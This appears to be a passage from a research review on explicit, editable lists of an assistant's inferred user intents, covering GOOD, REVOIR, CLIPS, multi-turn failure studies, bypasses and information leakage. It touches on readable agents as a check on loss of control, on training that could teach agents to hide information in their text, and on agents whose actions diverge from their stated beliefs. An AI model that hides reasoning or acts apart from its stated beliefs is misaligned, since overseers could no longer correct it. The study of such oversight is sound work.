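In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues make a more general case for checking an agent's understanding. They borrow the idea of common ground from research on human conversation, where it means the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. People establish it by looking for evidence that the other person has understood them. A user and an agent need common ground about the goal and how the agent plans to reach it, so that either can correct a misunderstanding before the agent does something that can't be undone.

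In one of their examples, a user asks for help planning a business trip and the agent plans a holiday. It books scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting and some guided tours. Each booking would be sensible for a holiday, and a user who objected to them one at a time might take a long time to correct the plan. A user who read the sentence "the user is travelling for leisure" would see the mistake behind all of them at once.

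Bansal and colleagues suggest showing users the preferences an agent has inferred. They point to a widely used feature, ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about users that they can inspect and delete. It closely resembles an intent list, but its entries are unweighted facts about a person rather than competing readings of the current request.

They also warn against telling users too much. An email assistant that asks about tone, length and recipients every time soon becomes a nuisance, as would an assistant that showed three hypotheses before renaming a file. A designer can use the utilities to decide when the assistant should interrupt. With H3 ruled out, deleting the installers becomes the best action once H1's weight passes about 0.71, so the designer could, for example, have the assistant show its list only when that weight is above 0.6.

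### Wrong beliefs and bad choices

Bansal and colleagues point out that an agent fixing a software bug can fail in several ways. It may not realise that the fix has to work with older versions of the program, which is a misunderstanding of the task. It may also understand the task but forget to update the tests. These failures need different corrections, and a list of hypotheses helps an overseer tell them apart.

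Suppose the assistant has deleted the installers and the user is upset. If the recorded weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, deletion had an expected value of 8.5 and was clearly the best choice given the belief. The belief was wrong, so the developer should look at how the assistant proposes and weights its hypotheses. But if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deletion had an expected value of only 2, compared with 4.4 for sorting. The assistant may have acted on H1 because it was the most likely hypothesis, or it may have given a mistaken deletion a utility of 0 instead of −10, which would have raised deletion's expected value to 5. In either case the belief may have been reasonable, and better guesses about users would not fix the problem.

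Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, write this division as a formula:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum is over the possible intents. The first factor is how well the model carries out the intent, and the second is how well it infers the intent. The formula holds only if the conversation affects the response only through the intent, an assumption the worked correction also relies on.

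To tell whether an end-to-end model misunderstood a request or failed to carry it out, a developer can state the request in full and run the model again. If the model now succeeds, it probably inferred the wrong intent the first time. This test works well in the laboratory but is less convenient after a real failure, because the developer has to find out what the user wanted, and a second run doesn't show what the model originally inferred.

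### Forbidding a hypothesis and keeping a record

GOOD and REVOIR regenerate their lists as the conversation continues. If the user strikes out H3 and then mentions the presentation again, the language model may well propose H3 a second time, perhaps in different words. To make the correction last, the program has to store it separately as a prohibition and check every new proposal against it. Somebody also has to decide how far the prohibition extends, since "Don't assume I'm hiding things" might apply to this folder, this afternoon or everything the assistant does for that user.

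A developer might want to forbid some hypotheses for all users. For example, the developer could bar the assistant from acting on the hypothesis that a user wants files permanently erased unless the user has used a word like "delete". A developer can give an end-to-end model the same rule as an instruction. With a list, a program can also check for the forbidden hypothesis and block it, though recognising a paraphrase takes a language model or a person.

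The record also shows near misses. If H1 had a weight of 0.70 and H2 had 0.30, the assistant would sort the folder and the user would be satisfied, but it would have come very close to deleting the installers. A developer who searched the records for cases like this could find a dangerous habit before anyone lost a file.

### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on readable agents

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes the most ambitious argument for keeping goals in readable text. Language agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in files. The program gives each sentence its role. The model summarises what the agent observes, the program files the summary as a belief, and the model then writes a plan based on the stored beliefs and goals. In one experiment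 with a simulated town, an agent called Sam Moore started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking neighbours for votes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design avoids some well-known difficulties of training an AI system with a numerical reward. It is hard to write a reward that captures what the designer wants. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the robot learned to flip the red brick over. A designer can just tell a language agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones. Even with a good reward, a system may learn the wrong goal. Agents that learned to open chests with keys, in a setting where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys when they had far more than they needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent would understand that a key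 is useful only for opening a chest.

The other part of the argument is that if an agent's goals and plans are sentences in a file, people can find out what it is trying to do and disable it if it is planning something dangerous. A less capable AI system could also read the file for them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate that, if somebody builds human-level AI, there is about a 10% chance that people lose control of it with catastrophic results. Depending on how much they assume language agents help, the figure falls to about 1.9% or 0.05%. The calculation shows how much the risk would fall if their assumptions were right, but it isn't evidence for those assumptions.

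This argument is incomplete for an assistant that has to work out what its user means. The Lego instruction is nearly unambiguous, but "clean up my downloads folder" could mean several things. A language agent might store exactly those words as its goal, and the user could read the file and find nothing to correct. The misreading would happen later, when the model turned the goal into a plan. Intent hypotheses put that interpretation in writing too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also note in a footnote that an agent could attach probabilities to its stored sentences. They knew of no agent that did so, but GOOD and REVOIR now do something similar for hypotheses about the user.

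They concede that the language model inside the agent remains opaque, but compare it to a person's neurons, which we don't need to understand to explain someone's actions by their reasons. The comparison works only if the stored sentences really are the agent's reasons, which is the main point sceptics dispute.

### Restating, planning and asking

Someone who prefers end-to-end instruction following can reply that a capable model doesn't need a list for most of this. Before it touches the folder, the model can write that the user seems worried about private files showing up during the talk, that it plans to move fourteen documents into another folder, and that it will wait for approval. If the user replies, "No, just sort it," the user has corrected the misreading before the model acts, and the transcript records the exchange. The restatement can also include qualifications that wouldn't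 fit neatly into three weighted sentences, and the user doesn't have to learn what a weight is to understand it.

For a single irreversible action, approving the assistant's plan is probably a better safeguard than reading its list of hypotheses. A user who sees "permanently delete 40 installers" can refuse without knowing which hypothesis led to it. If the user approves a plan, ordinary software can ensure that the assistant takes only the approved steps. A list doesn't provide a comparable guarantee, because an assistant with the right belief can still choose badly.

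The list is more useful than the plan when one mistaken belief affects many actions. If the user removes "move the payslips" from the plan, the assistant may still move the bank statements, because it still believes the user is worried about privacy. Two hypotheses can also lead to the same plan. Moving documents into a folder called "Admin" makes sense whether the user wants to find them easily or wants them off the screen.

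A restatement usually gives only one interpretation, so the user would not see a second one with a weight of 0.375. The user could ask for alternatives with a probability for each, but then the model would be writing a list of intent hypotheses. The remaining difference is whether the action is computed from that list.

The end-to-end approach also depends on the model's willingness to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie found that models rarely asked, even when they could recognise an ambiguous question. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring a restatement before every irreversible action. Liu and colleagues defend guessing what a typical user would want as a rational response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive answers. When a model does guess, it is especially important that it can drop the guess if the user says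 more.

### Recovering from a wrong assumption

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this on a large scale. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. For example, a problem about making snowballs became a question about how long making them would take, followed by separate messages giving the production rate, the target of 60 and the fact that some melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once, and the strongest models declined about as much as the weak ones.

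The models often guessed the missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Two models trained to reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

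Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the user's messages. The scores below are averages, in per cent, over programming, database queries, calls to software tools and arithmetic problems:

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces together, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
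| One piece per turn, each time repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last rows, the model gets every piece in a single message, but in the last row that message comes at the end of a conversation that contains the model's own earlier attempts. GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower in the last row than in the second, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The earlier attempts appear to keep lowering performance even after the user has restated everything.

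This counts against the claim that users can correct an end-to-end model as they go. Telling it "no, just sort it" adds a line to the conversation, but the mistaken interpretation and everything the model wrote based on it remain. Deleting H3 from a list removes the interpretation, as long as the assistant acts from the list. But the table also suggests that users could copy their messages into a new conversation, which is simpler and requires no hypotheses or weights.

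The experiment doesn't quite test correction, however. The simulated users supply new details but, as Liu and colleagues point out, don't object when the model has assumed something false. A real user who read "I take it you want the private files hidden" would usually object if that were wrong. Models may recover better from a plain "no" than from a new fact that implicitly contradicts what they assumed.

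### Newer models

In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. So on this benchmark, newer models still have the problem that Laban and Hayashi first found in older ones.

They then added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A second model carries out the request. GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6% and DeepSeek to 81.9%. With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator reached 73.9%, compared with 54.7% for a summary of the conversation and 56.5% for a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user. The rewritten request is a readable statement of intent, and it governs the action because the second model receives nothing else.

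This is encouraging for explicit intent, but it is weaker support for a weighted list. The mediator writes a single interpretation with no alternatives, and no person checked or edited it. It also used guidelines that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the original complete instructions, using five examples from each task. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% when it received all the pieces together in a new conversation. The two setups differ somewhat, but much of the mediator's benefit may come from leaving out the model's earlier attempts.

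Liu and colleagues argue instead that users leave out information, that models fill the gap with what an average user would want, and that larger models can't recover information the user never gave. This explanation is plausible for the first few turns but fits the final turn less well, because by then the simulated user has supplied every piece.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports smaller losses for ten models tested on questions that require looking things up. When a simulated user gave the clues one at a time, and the search used all of the user's messages so far, answers were 11.7% worse on average. Part of the loss came from the search, which found different documents when the wording changed. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but still lost 5.4 points out of 100, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, so an end-to-end model does not have to get lost.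 For some search methods, repeating the earlier clues removed all of the loss, which favours restating over keeping a list. However, the clues in this study describe a fact the user is looking for, and a wrong guess about them may be easier to drop than a wrong guess about what the user wants done.

In a long conversation, a new request can undo an old one. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks, each with eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. An overseer who corrects an assistant in conversation would have to watch for such losses. A list could keep the old requirement in view, although a model can read a requirement and still write code that breaks it.

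Two medical studies provide less direct evidence. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, though the questions differ, so the follow-ups may have been harder. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that larger models usually kept to a correct answer when a user pressed them with wrong suggestions, but were much worse at keeping to a decision not to answer. An assistant that rightly holds off because it is unsure what the user wants might likewise give in and act.

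Together, the newer results make it unwise to rely on conversation alone to correct an assistant. They don't show that a weighted list is the best remedy, because none of these studies compares striking out a hypothesis with telling a model that it is wrong or with starting a new conversation.

### GOOD's interpretability score

Ma and colleagues compare GOOD with end-to-end agents on interpretability, and GOOD scores much higher. A language model judge reads the conversation and any goal reasoning the agent has displayed, then gives up to ten points for how clearly each action can be traced to that reasoning. A second score measures whether the conversation justifies each goal that the agent adds or removes.

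For GOOD, the judge receives the full list of goals with their scores at every round. The end-to-end agents provide nothing similar, and the judge's instructions count the absence of explicit reasoning as a failure of interpretability. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the large gap between the two is "expected by design". They still conclude that the results confirm an explicit list of goals is the key feature that makes behaviour interpretable, although the scoring rules had already built in that conclusion.

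The comparison was also unfair to the end-to-end agents. They lost points for not explaining themselves, although their instructions told them to return only the names of the actions they chose. A fairer baseline would have restated the request and given a reason for each action. It might have scored nearly as well as GOOD without keeping a list.

An overseer also cannot tell from the score whether the list is faithful, since an agent that wrote its goals to match actions it had already chosen would also score well. The overseer could still use the score to compare two agents that both keep lists, because the judge is asked whether the top goal justifies the action, and a muddled list should lose points.

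The score doesn't show that the list is useful to people either. The human raters in Ma and colleagues' experiments judged shopping baskets, robot actions and conversations, but nobody asked them to use the goals to predict what GOOD would do or to spot a misunderstanding. Ma and colleagues leave human corrections of the goals to future work, so their experiments don't show how GOOD acts on the remaining goals after a person removes one.

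## Does the list determine what the assistant does?

The worked correction rests on the assumption that the assistant computes its action from the list alone. In many working assistants, the step that chooses the action also reads the conversation. This creates a bypass, a route by which information reaches the action without passing through the list. Developers can usually check for one by looking at what the program feeds into the action step.

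### The condition for a list with no bypass

A list has no bypass if, once its contents are fixed, the conversation has no further effect on the action. In symbols:

P(action | list, situation, conversation) = P(action | list, situation)

The situation is whatever the assistant is working on, here the files in the folder. A developer could test the condition with two conversations, one with the remark about the presentation and one without it. After each, the developer would give the assistant the same list and weights and run it many times. If the assistant hides the payslips more often after the conversation with the remark, information from that conversation is affecting its actions without passing through the list.

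The formula has to include the situation because an assistant can't sort a folder without looking at it. But the folder can also contain hints about the user. A file called "3pm talk FINAL" suggests a presentation about as clearly as the user's remark did, and an assistant might act on it even if the developer had hidden the whole conversation.

Meeting the condition doesn't prove that the list affects what the assistant does. An assistant that sorts every folder alphabetically, whatever the user wants, meets it. To test this, the developer has to edit the list while keeping the conversation the same. An overseer needs to know both that the edit changes the action and that the conversation can't change it back.

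In theory, an assistant loses nothing by acting only on its belief. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 1965 result that an exact posterior contains everything in the history that bears on the best action. The theorem about assistance games by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has a similar form. Ma and colleagues also cite the 1965 result in the theory behind GOOD, but GOOD itself departs from it.

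### Four ways to connect the list to the action

| Design | What the action step reads | What striking out H3 guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit planner computes the action (CLIPS) | Weighted goals, the situation and the person's latest move | H3 no longer counts for or against any action |
| A language model suggests actions, and the program scores each one against every hypothesis (REVOIR in theory) | The hypotheses and weights when scoring; possibly the conversation too when suggesting | H3 no longer affects the scores, but it may still affect which actions the model suggests |
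| The likely goals go into a prompt beside the full dialogue (GOOD) | The goals, their scores and the whole conversation | Nothing, though hiding the files may become less likely |
| A model writes the list separately | The conversation | Nothing |

### CLIPS: an explicit planner

CLIPS, short for "cooperative language-guided inverse plan search", is the 2024 system by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that works out which red key a person means. It is a precursor of REVOIR. It keeps a set of possible goals, each paired with a plan for how the person and the assistant could reach it together. For every action the assistant could take, it calculates

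expected cost of a = Σ wⁱ Qⁱ(s, a)

where wⁱ is the weight of pair i, and Qⁱ(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching that goal if the assistant takes action a in situation s. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

The person's words affect only the goal weights. When someone says "Can you pass me the red key?", a language model estimates how probable that sentence would be under each plan, and CLIPS updates the weights to match. The planner never receives the sentence, and it uses the person's latest move only to calculate how much effort each goal would now take. If an overseer sets a goal's weight to zero, that goal's term disappears from every sum.

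The deletion also lasts in CLIPS, because CLIPS lists all the goals at the start and each update multiplies the old weight by a likelihood. A weight of zero therefore stays at zero whatever the person says next. GOOD and REVOIR would need a stored prohibition to get the same result.

CLIPS also doesn't treat its own past actions as evidence of what the person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added this precaution because an assistant that had done nothing might otherwise infer that the person didn't need help. The precaution would also be useful after a correction, because an assistant that has already hidden one payslip shouldn't take that as a sign that the user wants the others hidden.

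The main drawback is that somebody has to define each goal as a set of world states in a formal planning language. In the maze the possible goals were four coloured gems, and in a simulated home they were 6 to 12 household tasks. It would be much harder to define "files that the user wouldn't want an audience to see". In these small worlds, acting only on the inferred goals doesn't seem to have hurt performance much. CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V given the same information, although GPT-4V is now so old that the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

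### REVOIR: scoring suggested actions

In theory, REVOIR picks whichever of the language model's suggested actions has the highest weighted average score. After the user deletes H3, sorting the folder should therefore score higher than hiding the files, as in the worked correction.

But the program can choose sorting only if the model suggests it. A model that has read the conversation might suggest three ways of hiding the payslips and no way of sorting the folder. The program would then choose the best of the three, and the files would still disappear from view.

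More suggestions reduce this risk. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one. The bound depends on the chance that every suggestion misses the good actions. If each suggestion has an 80% chance of missing, five independent suggestions all miss about a third of the time, and twenty all miss about 1% of the time. Real suggestions may be far from independent, since a model can propose the same idea five times in different words.

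In the experiments, REVOIR didn't choose between several actions. For question answering, it generated only one answer, to save computation. The prompt for that answer contains the user's question, the conversation so far, the list of interpretations with the likeliest first, and an instruction to write a sentence about which interpretation best fits the conversation. The model therefore repeats the inference that the weights were supposed to settle, and it could easily return to an interpretation whose weight an overseer had lowered. The scores determine whether REVOIR answers or asks a question, but not the content of the answer. In practice, this version works much like GOOD.

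The household version comes closer to having no bypass. It too generates a single plan to score, and uses the score to decide when to stop asking questions. But once the robot starts cooking, the prompt used to choose its actions contains the belief, the task and the kitchen layout, but not the dialogue. Later steps add only the robot's previous actions and their results. If the user has mentioned non-dairy milk, that information can reach the robot only through the list.

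Even so, deleting "drinks coffee with milk" from the list doesn't guarantee black coffee. The prompt also instructs the model to do the task the way it thinks the user would prefer, and the model has learned in training that many people take milk. This isn't a bypass as the formula defines it, because the information doesn't come from the conversation, but the user still gets milk. An overseer who wants black coffee would do better to add "drinks coffee black" than to delete the milk entry.

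### GOOD: goals beside the transcript

GOOD's planner receives the goal sets that have passed the threshold, the ones that haven't, their scores, the possible actions, the actions taken so far and the full transcript. The prompt instructs the planner to choose only actions that serve the goals it can be certain about, and includes the transcript in case it helps with those goals. But nothing in the program prevents the planner from acting on something else in the conversation.

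Suppose the user strikes out H3. The prompt still contains "I'm presenting from this laptop at three", so the planner can make the same inference that put H3 on the list and hide the files. This might not seem to break its instructions, since moving the payslips into a folder called "Admin" arguably makes them easier to find, as H2 requires. Deleting H3 could also leave H2 with too few competing hypotheses to beat, so that no goal passes the threshold for action. The planner would then have no certain goal and only the hints in the transcript to go on. The prompt allows it to talk to the user instead, which would be the best outcome here.

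There is some evidence that models repeat the inference when they can. Lidayan and colleagues tested an arrangement like GOOD's, in which a model wrote down its beliefs but could also read the full history. They read the models' reasoning and found that access to the history led the models to rebuild their beliefs from scratch. Those beliefs were about puzzles and games, and nobody had edited them, but a planner that rebuilds its beliefs from the transcript could easily undo a correction.

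Ma and colleagues compare GOOD to a "reasoning context manager" that helps the planner focus on the parts of the conversation relevant to the likely goals. This is a sensible use of a list, and it fits GOOD's large gain in the household task. But it means the list guides the planner without controlling it. We can't tell from the design whether an edit to the list would change the action nine times out of ten or hardly ever.

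### Lists that feed nothing

A developer can ask almost any chat model to list what the user may want and then show the user that list. If the model then acts on the conversation as usual, striking out H3 changes only what is on the screen. The assistant becomes similar to GOOD if the program puts the edited list back into the conversation before the model acts.

A separate list may still be accurate enough to warn an overseer. The architecture does not guarantee this, so it requires statistical tests of whether models act on the beliefs they state. Some caution is warranted because Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that agents in simple grid worlds often represented task-relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

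### The cost of closing the bypass

A developer could close GOOD's bypass by deleting the transcript from the planner's prompt, but the planner would then lose whatever the list leaves out. For example, if the user said in passing that the tax folder is off limits, and the model that writes the list omitted this, the planner's prompt would not contain the restriction.

Other researchers have built language-model agents along these lines, but the agents' beliefs are about the state of a task, not what a user wants. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program calculates the posterior by Bayes' rule and gives it to the language model as the only context for its decision. The paper argues that an agent working from a written history can miss information that the text leaves out and react to superficial details of wording. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) keeps its belief as a set of short plain-language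 claims with stated probabilities, which is closer in form to a list of intent hypotheses.

Lidayan and colleagues measured how much the restriction hurts performance. Their system, ABBEL, calls a language model twice at each step. The first call updates a written belief using the previous belief, the last action and its result. The second chooses an action using only the task instructions and the new belief. They tested the system on five tasks, including the word game Wordle, a code-breaking game and a simulated customer service job in which the model had to diagnose a fault from the customer's answers.

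When models could read only the belief they had written, instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are 2025 models, and Gemini's smaller losses suggest that better models may write better beliefs. Where the loss was large, models that wrote a belief and could also read the history generally did better, so the loss came mostly from the missing history rather than the extra work of writing a belief.

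Lidayan and colleagues could often trace the failures to a particular omission or error in the belief. One model wrongly assumed that the secret code couldn't contain repeated characters, and other models' beliefs included events that had never happened. A model with the full history can check such a mistake against what happened, but a model with only the belief carries it forward until a new result contradicts it, by which time it may have wasted too many turns to recover. Similarly, the list in the downloads example might wrongly record the user as saying the installers could be removed. The transcript would contradict this, but the planner couldn't see it.

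Lidayan and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded it for the quality of its beliefs as well as for success. This cut its performance gap with the full-history version from 21% to 8% in a collaborative coding task. It closed the gap in a number-guessing game, where they had a grader designed for that game.

An intent list would be harder to grade in this way. In a guessing game the answer is known, so a program can check a belief against it, but the assistant doesn't know what the user wants. The coding task used a more general grader that rewarded beliefs that let the model reconstruct past information. For intent lists, that reward would favour entries that repeat what the user said, including the remark that prompted a hypothesis the user had rejected.

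The restriction can also shorten an assistant's reasoning. DeepSeek R1 used 62% less text on average to reason about its next action when it worked from a belief, because it didn't have to go through the whole history again. For an assistant that works for hours, a short list could take less compute to use and be easier to check.

### Information leakage

A list can meet the formal condition and still pass on most of the conversation. In two of Lidayan and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro copied every answer it received into its belief word for word, and the belief grew longer than the history it was meant to replace. A list of intentions could do the same on a smaller scale. If H2 reads "The user wants to find the slides quickly before presenting at three", striking out H3 leaves the remark about the presentation on the list.

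Researchers have studied a numerical version of this problem in concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020. These are neural networks that must make their predictions through named concepts. To identify a bird, for instance, a network might first estimate whether it has features such as a red crown or a hooked beak, then name the species from those estimates alone. An expert who sees that the beak estimate is wrong can correct it and let the network predict again. This is much like correcting an intent hypothesis, and the network appears to have no way to bypass the concepts.

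But the estimates are numbers, which can carry extra information. During training, the network might learn to output 0.91 for "red crown" when the bird has long legs and 0.94 when it has short ones, and the final step might learn to use the difference. Researchers call this information leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes it to the training method, which requires each part of the bottleneck to contain its own concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. An expert who corrects "red crown" to 1 may therefore also erase the information about the legs.

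*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that leakage is more likely when the named concepts don't fully describe the task. Intent lists are always incomplete, so leakage is a serious concern for anyone who trains the list and the action step together. GOOD and REVOIR avoid one source of leakage because they prompt existing models and don't train them to make the list more useful to the planner, but careless wording can still cause leakage.

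Leakage doesn't always prevent corrections from working. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalised extra information during training, and the networks' accuracy then rose steadily as simulated experts corrected more groups of concepts. Networks limited to yes-or-no concepts also leaked little, but their accuracy started much lower and improved slowly when the experts corrected only a few concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some networks built to allow leakage, including some with a small deliberate bypass, respond to corrections at least as well as low-leakage networks. This works only if corrections leave the leaked information intact and the information about each concept stays in its own place.

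That is encouraging for a designer who wants to let the planner see some of the conversation, but these experiments test a different kind of correction. The expert supplies the true value of a concept, and the correction succeeds if accuracy rises, so extra information from elsewhere is often welcome. A user who strikes out H3 wants to stop a mistaken idea from having any influence. Leaked information about the presentation could bring that idea back, even if a similar leak would be harmless when an overseer is adding a fact.

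### What the stored sentences mean

Even if a developer closes the bypass and removes every leak, a language model still has to interpret the sentences on the list, and it may not interpret them as the overseer does. An overseer who reads "wants to delete nothing" may assume the installers are safe, while the model moves them to the recycle bin because it doesn't count that as deletion. Or the overseer may approve "get private files out of sight" with the payslips in mind, and the model hides only the medical letters. REVOIR uses separate prompts to propose hypotheses, score them and act on them, so the model could interpret the same sentence differently each time. CLIPS largely avoids this problem because a program can check whether a state of the world satisfies a goal.

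Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini faced an objection of this kind to their claim that a language agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored sentences. One reader replied that this can't be true of every architecture, because text inside an agent needn't mean what the same words mean to us. The reader's example was BabyAGI, a simple agent that keeps its tasks in a queue. Someone could add code that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when the agent retrieves it. The agent would behave exactly as before, but anyone who read the queue as plain English would misunderstand it completely.

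Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that they didn't need the sentences to have their ordinary meanings. In the modified BabyAGI, the stored sentence "Do not write a poem about existential risk" functions as a plan to write one. Someone who knows the architecture can work this out and translate the whole queue. They argued that people can recover such a translation from any language agent's architecture, and that this is enough to make the agent interpretable. They accepted that interpreting the stored text requires knowing how the agent works.

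The reply works for the modified BabyAGI because ordinary code does the reversing, and a programmer can read that code. It works less well for an assistant like REVOIR. REVOIR's code shows that the program sends each hypothesis to a language model and multiplies the resulting score by a weight, but not which files the model would classify as private. That depends on billions of numbers inside the model, and reading the architecture doesn't reveal what they mean. The reply is also more useful to a developer than to a user, who has only the English sentence.

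Modern language models usually interpret ordinary sentences much as people do, and Lidayan and colleagues found the beliefs written by their untrained models easy to understand. But training could change this. Another critic of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warned that reinforcement learning might push an agent's text away from normal English or teach it to hide information in the wording. One of Lidayan and colleagues' methods rewards shorter beliefs, which might encourage private abbreviations. If developers train an assistant's list for performance, they should check afterwards that the action step still interprets the entries as people do.

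### Recommenders with editable profiles

Text profiles in some recommendation systems are probably the nearest thing to a tested, editable intent list. They describe a user's tastes in plain language, and the user can edit them to change what the system recommends. The profiles describe lasting tastes and usually have no weights, but the central question for both is whether the system's behaviour follows the edit.

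*SteerEval* (2026) observes that earlier work had largely assumed that users could change their recommendations by editing the profile. One exception was *TEARS* (2024), which found no established way to measure the effect of such edits and devised three tests: correcting a badly wrong profile, fixing a small error, and using the profile to give an instruction for a particular occasion.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example of how to run such a test carefully. It describes a system that recommends clothes, films and music. One model describes each item from its picture, trailer or sound, and another combines the descriptions of the items a user has chosen into a written profile. A text encoder turns the profile into a row of numbers, which the system uses to score the items in the catalogue.

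To test this, they took one concept at a time, such as a film genre or a colour of clothing. If the concept was in the profile, a language model removed every reference to it, including implicit ones, and left the rest alone. If the concept was absent, the model added a single mention. They then compared the new recommendations with the catalogue's labels. Removing "horror" should move horror films down the ranking, and adding it should move them up. Öncel and colleagues report that the edits did steer the recommendations. Removing implicit references would matter for intent lists too, since deleting H3 achieves little if H2 still mentions the presentation.

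Öncel and colleagues also addressed the problem that a general text encoder may give similar numbers to two profiles that sound alike but describe quite different tastes. They first trained the encoder to predict the labels of the items each user had chosen, so that a change in wording would produce the corresponding change in recommendations. This helps because the catalogue has labels to check against. The files in a downloads folder aren't labelled by whether their owner considers them private.

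Their system also has an optional bypass. For a user with a known history, it can replace the text with numbers calculated directly from that history, which gives more accurate recommendations. In that mode, the profile on the screen doesn't produce the recommendations. When the user edits the profile, the system switches to using the text, so in everyday use some of the change after an edit could come from the switch rather than from the edited words. Bypasses like this are tempting because the history contains useful information that the profile leaves out.

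*CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that gives a user's edits lasting precedence over the interests it has inferred. GOOD and REVOIR lack this kind of stored correction. In *CLEAR*, the edits affect both the step that finds candidate items and the step that ranks them. An assistant like REVOIR would need the same arrangement, because an edit that changes only the scores can't help if every suggested action would hide files. However, *CLEAR* keeps the existing ranking systems, which probably still weigh an edited interest against other information about the user.

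### Testing edits to an intent list

No published experiment appears to have edited a language-model assistant's weighted list of intent hypotheses and measured whether the assistant's behaviour changed accordingly. GOOD has not yet tested this, and in REVOIR the simulated users only send messages, so nobody edits the list.

The household results for REVOIR do provide some indirect evidence. Without examples from other users, the factored belief did much better than the joint belief. Both versions used the same model, and neither could read the dialogue while cooking. What they had learned about the user could influence the robot's actions only through the belief, so the belief must have affected what the robot did. This doesn't show that removing one preference would change only the matching action.

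This would be fairly easy to test directly. In the downloads example, a developer could run the assistant many times with the remark about the presentation and H3 on the list, many times with the remark but H3 deleted, and many times with neither. Suppose the assistant hid the payslips in 70% of runs with both, 60% with H3 deleted and 10% with neither (these numbers are invented). Deleting H3 would then have removed only a sixth of the remark's effect, and the user would be wrong to think that the deletion had stopped the remark from influencing the assistant.

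## Do language models act on the beliefs they state?

When an assistant writes its list in one step and chooses its action in another, editing the list may not change the action, but the list could still be a good guide to what the assistant will do. An overseer can learn a lot from a weight of 0.5 on H3 if the assistant then acts as though the privacy hypothesis has an even chance of being true, but nothing if the weight is unrelated to the assistant's choices.

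Researchers can check this from outside the model by collecting many of its stated beliefs and actions and testing whether the actions are consistent with the beliefs. Most of these experiments concern facts about the world, such as whether a patient is ill, rather than what a user wants.

### Sufficiency and monotonicity

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose two such tests. They describe a case to a model and ask it to state a probability. In a separate conversation, they describe the same case and ask the model to choose an action. Separating the conversations prevents the model from choosing an action just to match the probability it stated.

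The tests check whether a roughly rational decision maker who really held the stated beliefs could have produced the same actions. This decision maker may choose partly at random or lean towards a default action. Formally, it sets the probabilities q of its actions to maximise

Σ q_a × EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the stated belief, and C is a convex penalty that allows for randomness and habit. Yamin and colleagues don't assume that they know the utilities. They do require an action's utility to depend only on the action and the truth. If it could also depend on other details of the case, some set of utilities would explain any behaviour at all.

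A decision maker of this kind meets a condition called sufficiency. Once we know its belief, its action gives us no further information about the truth:

P(action | stated belief, truth) = P(action | stated belief)

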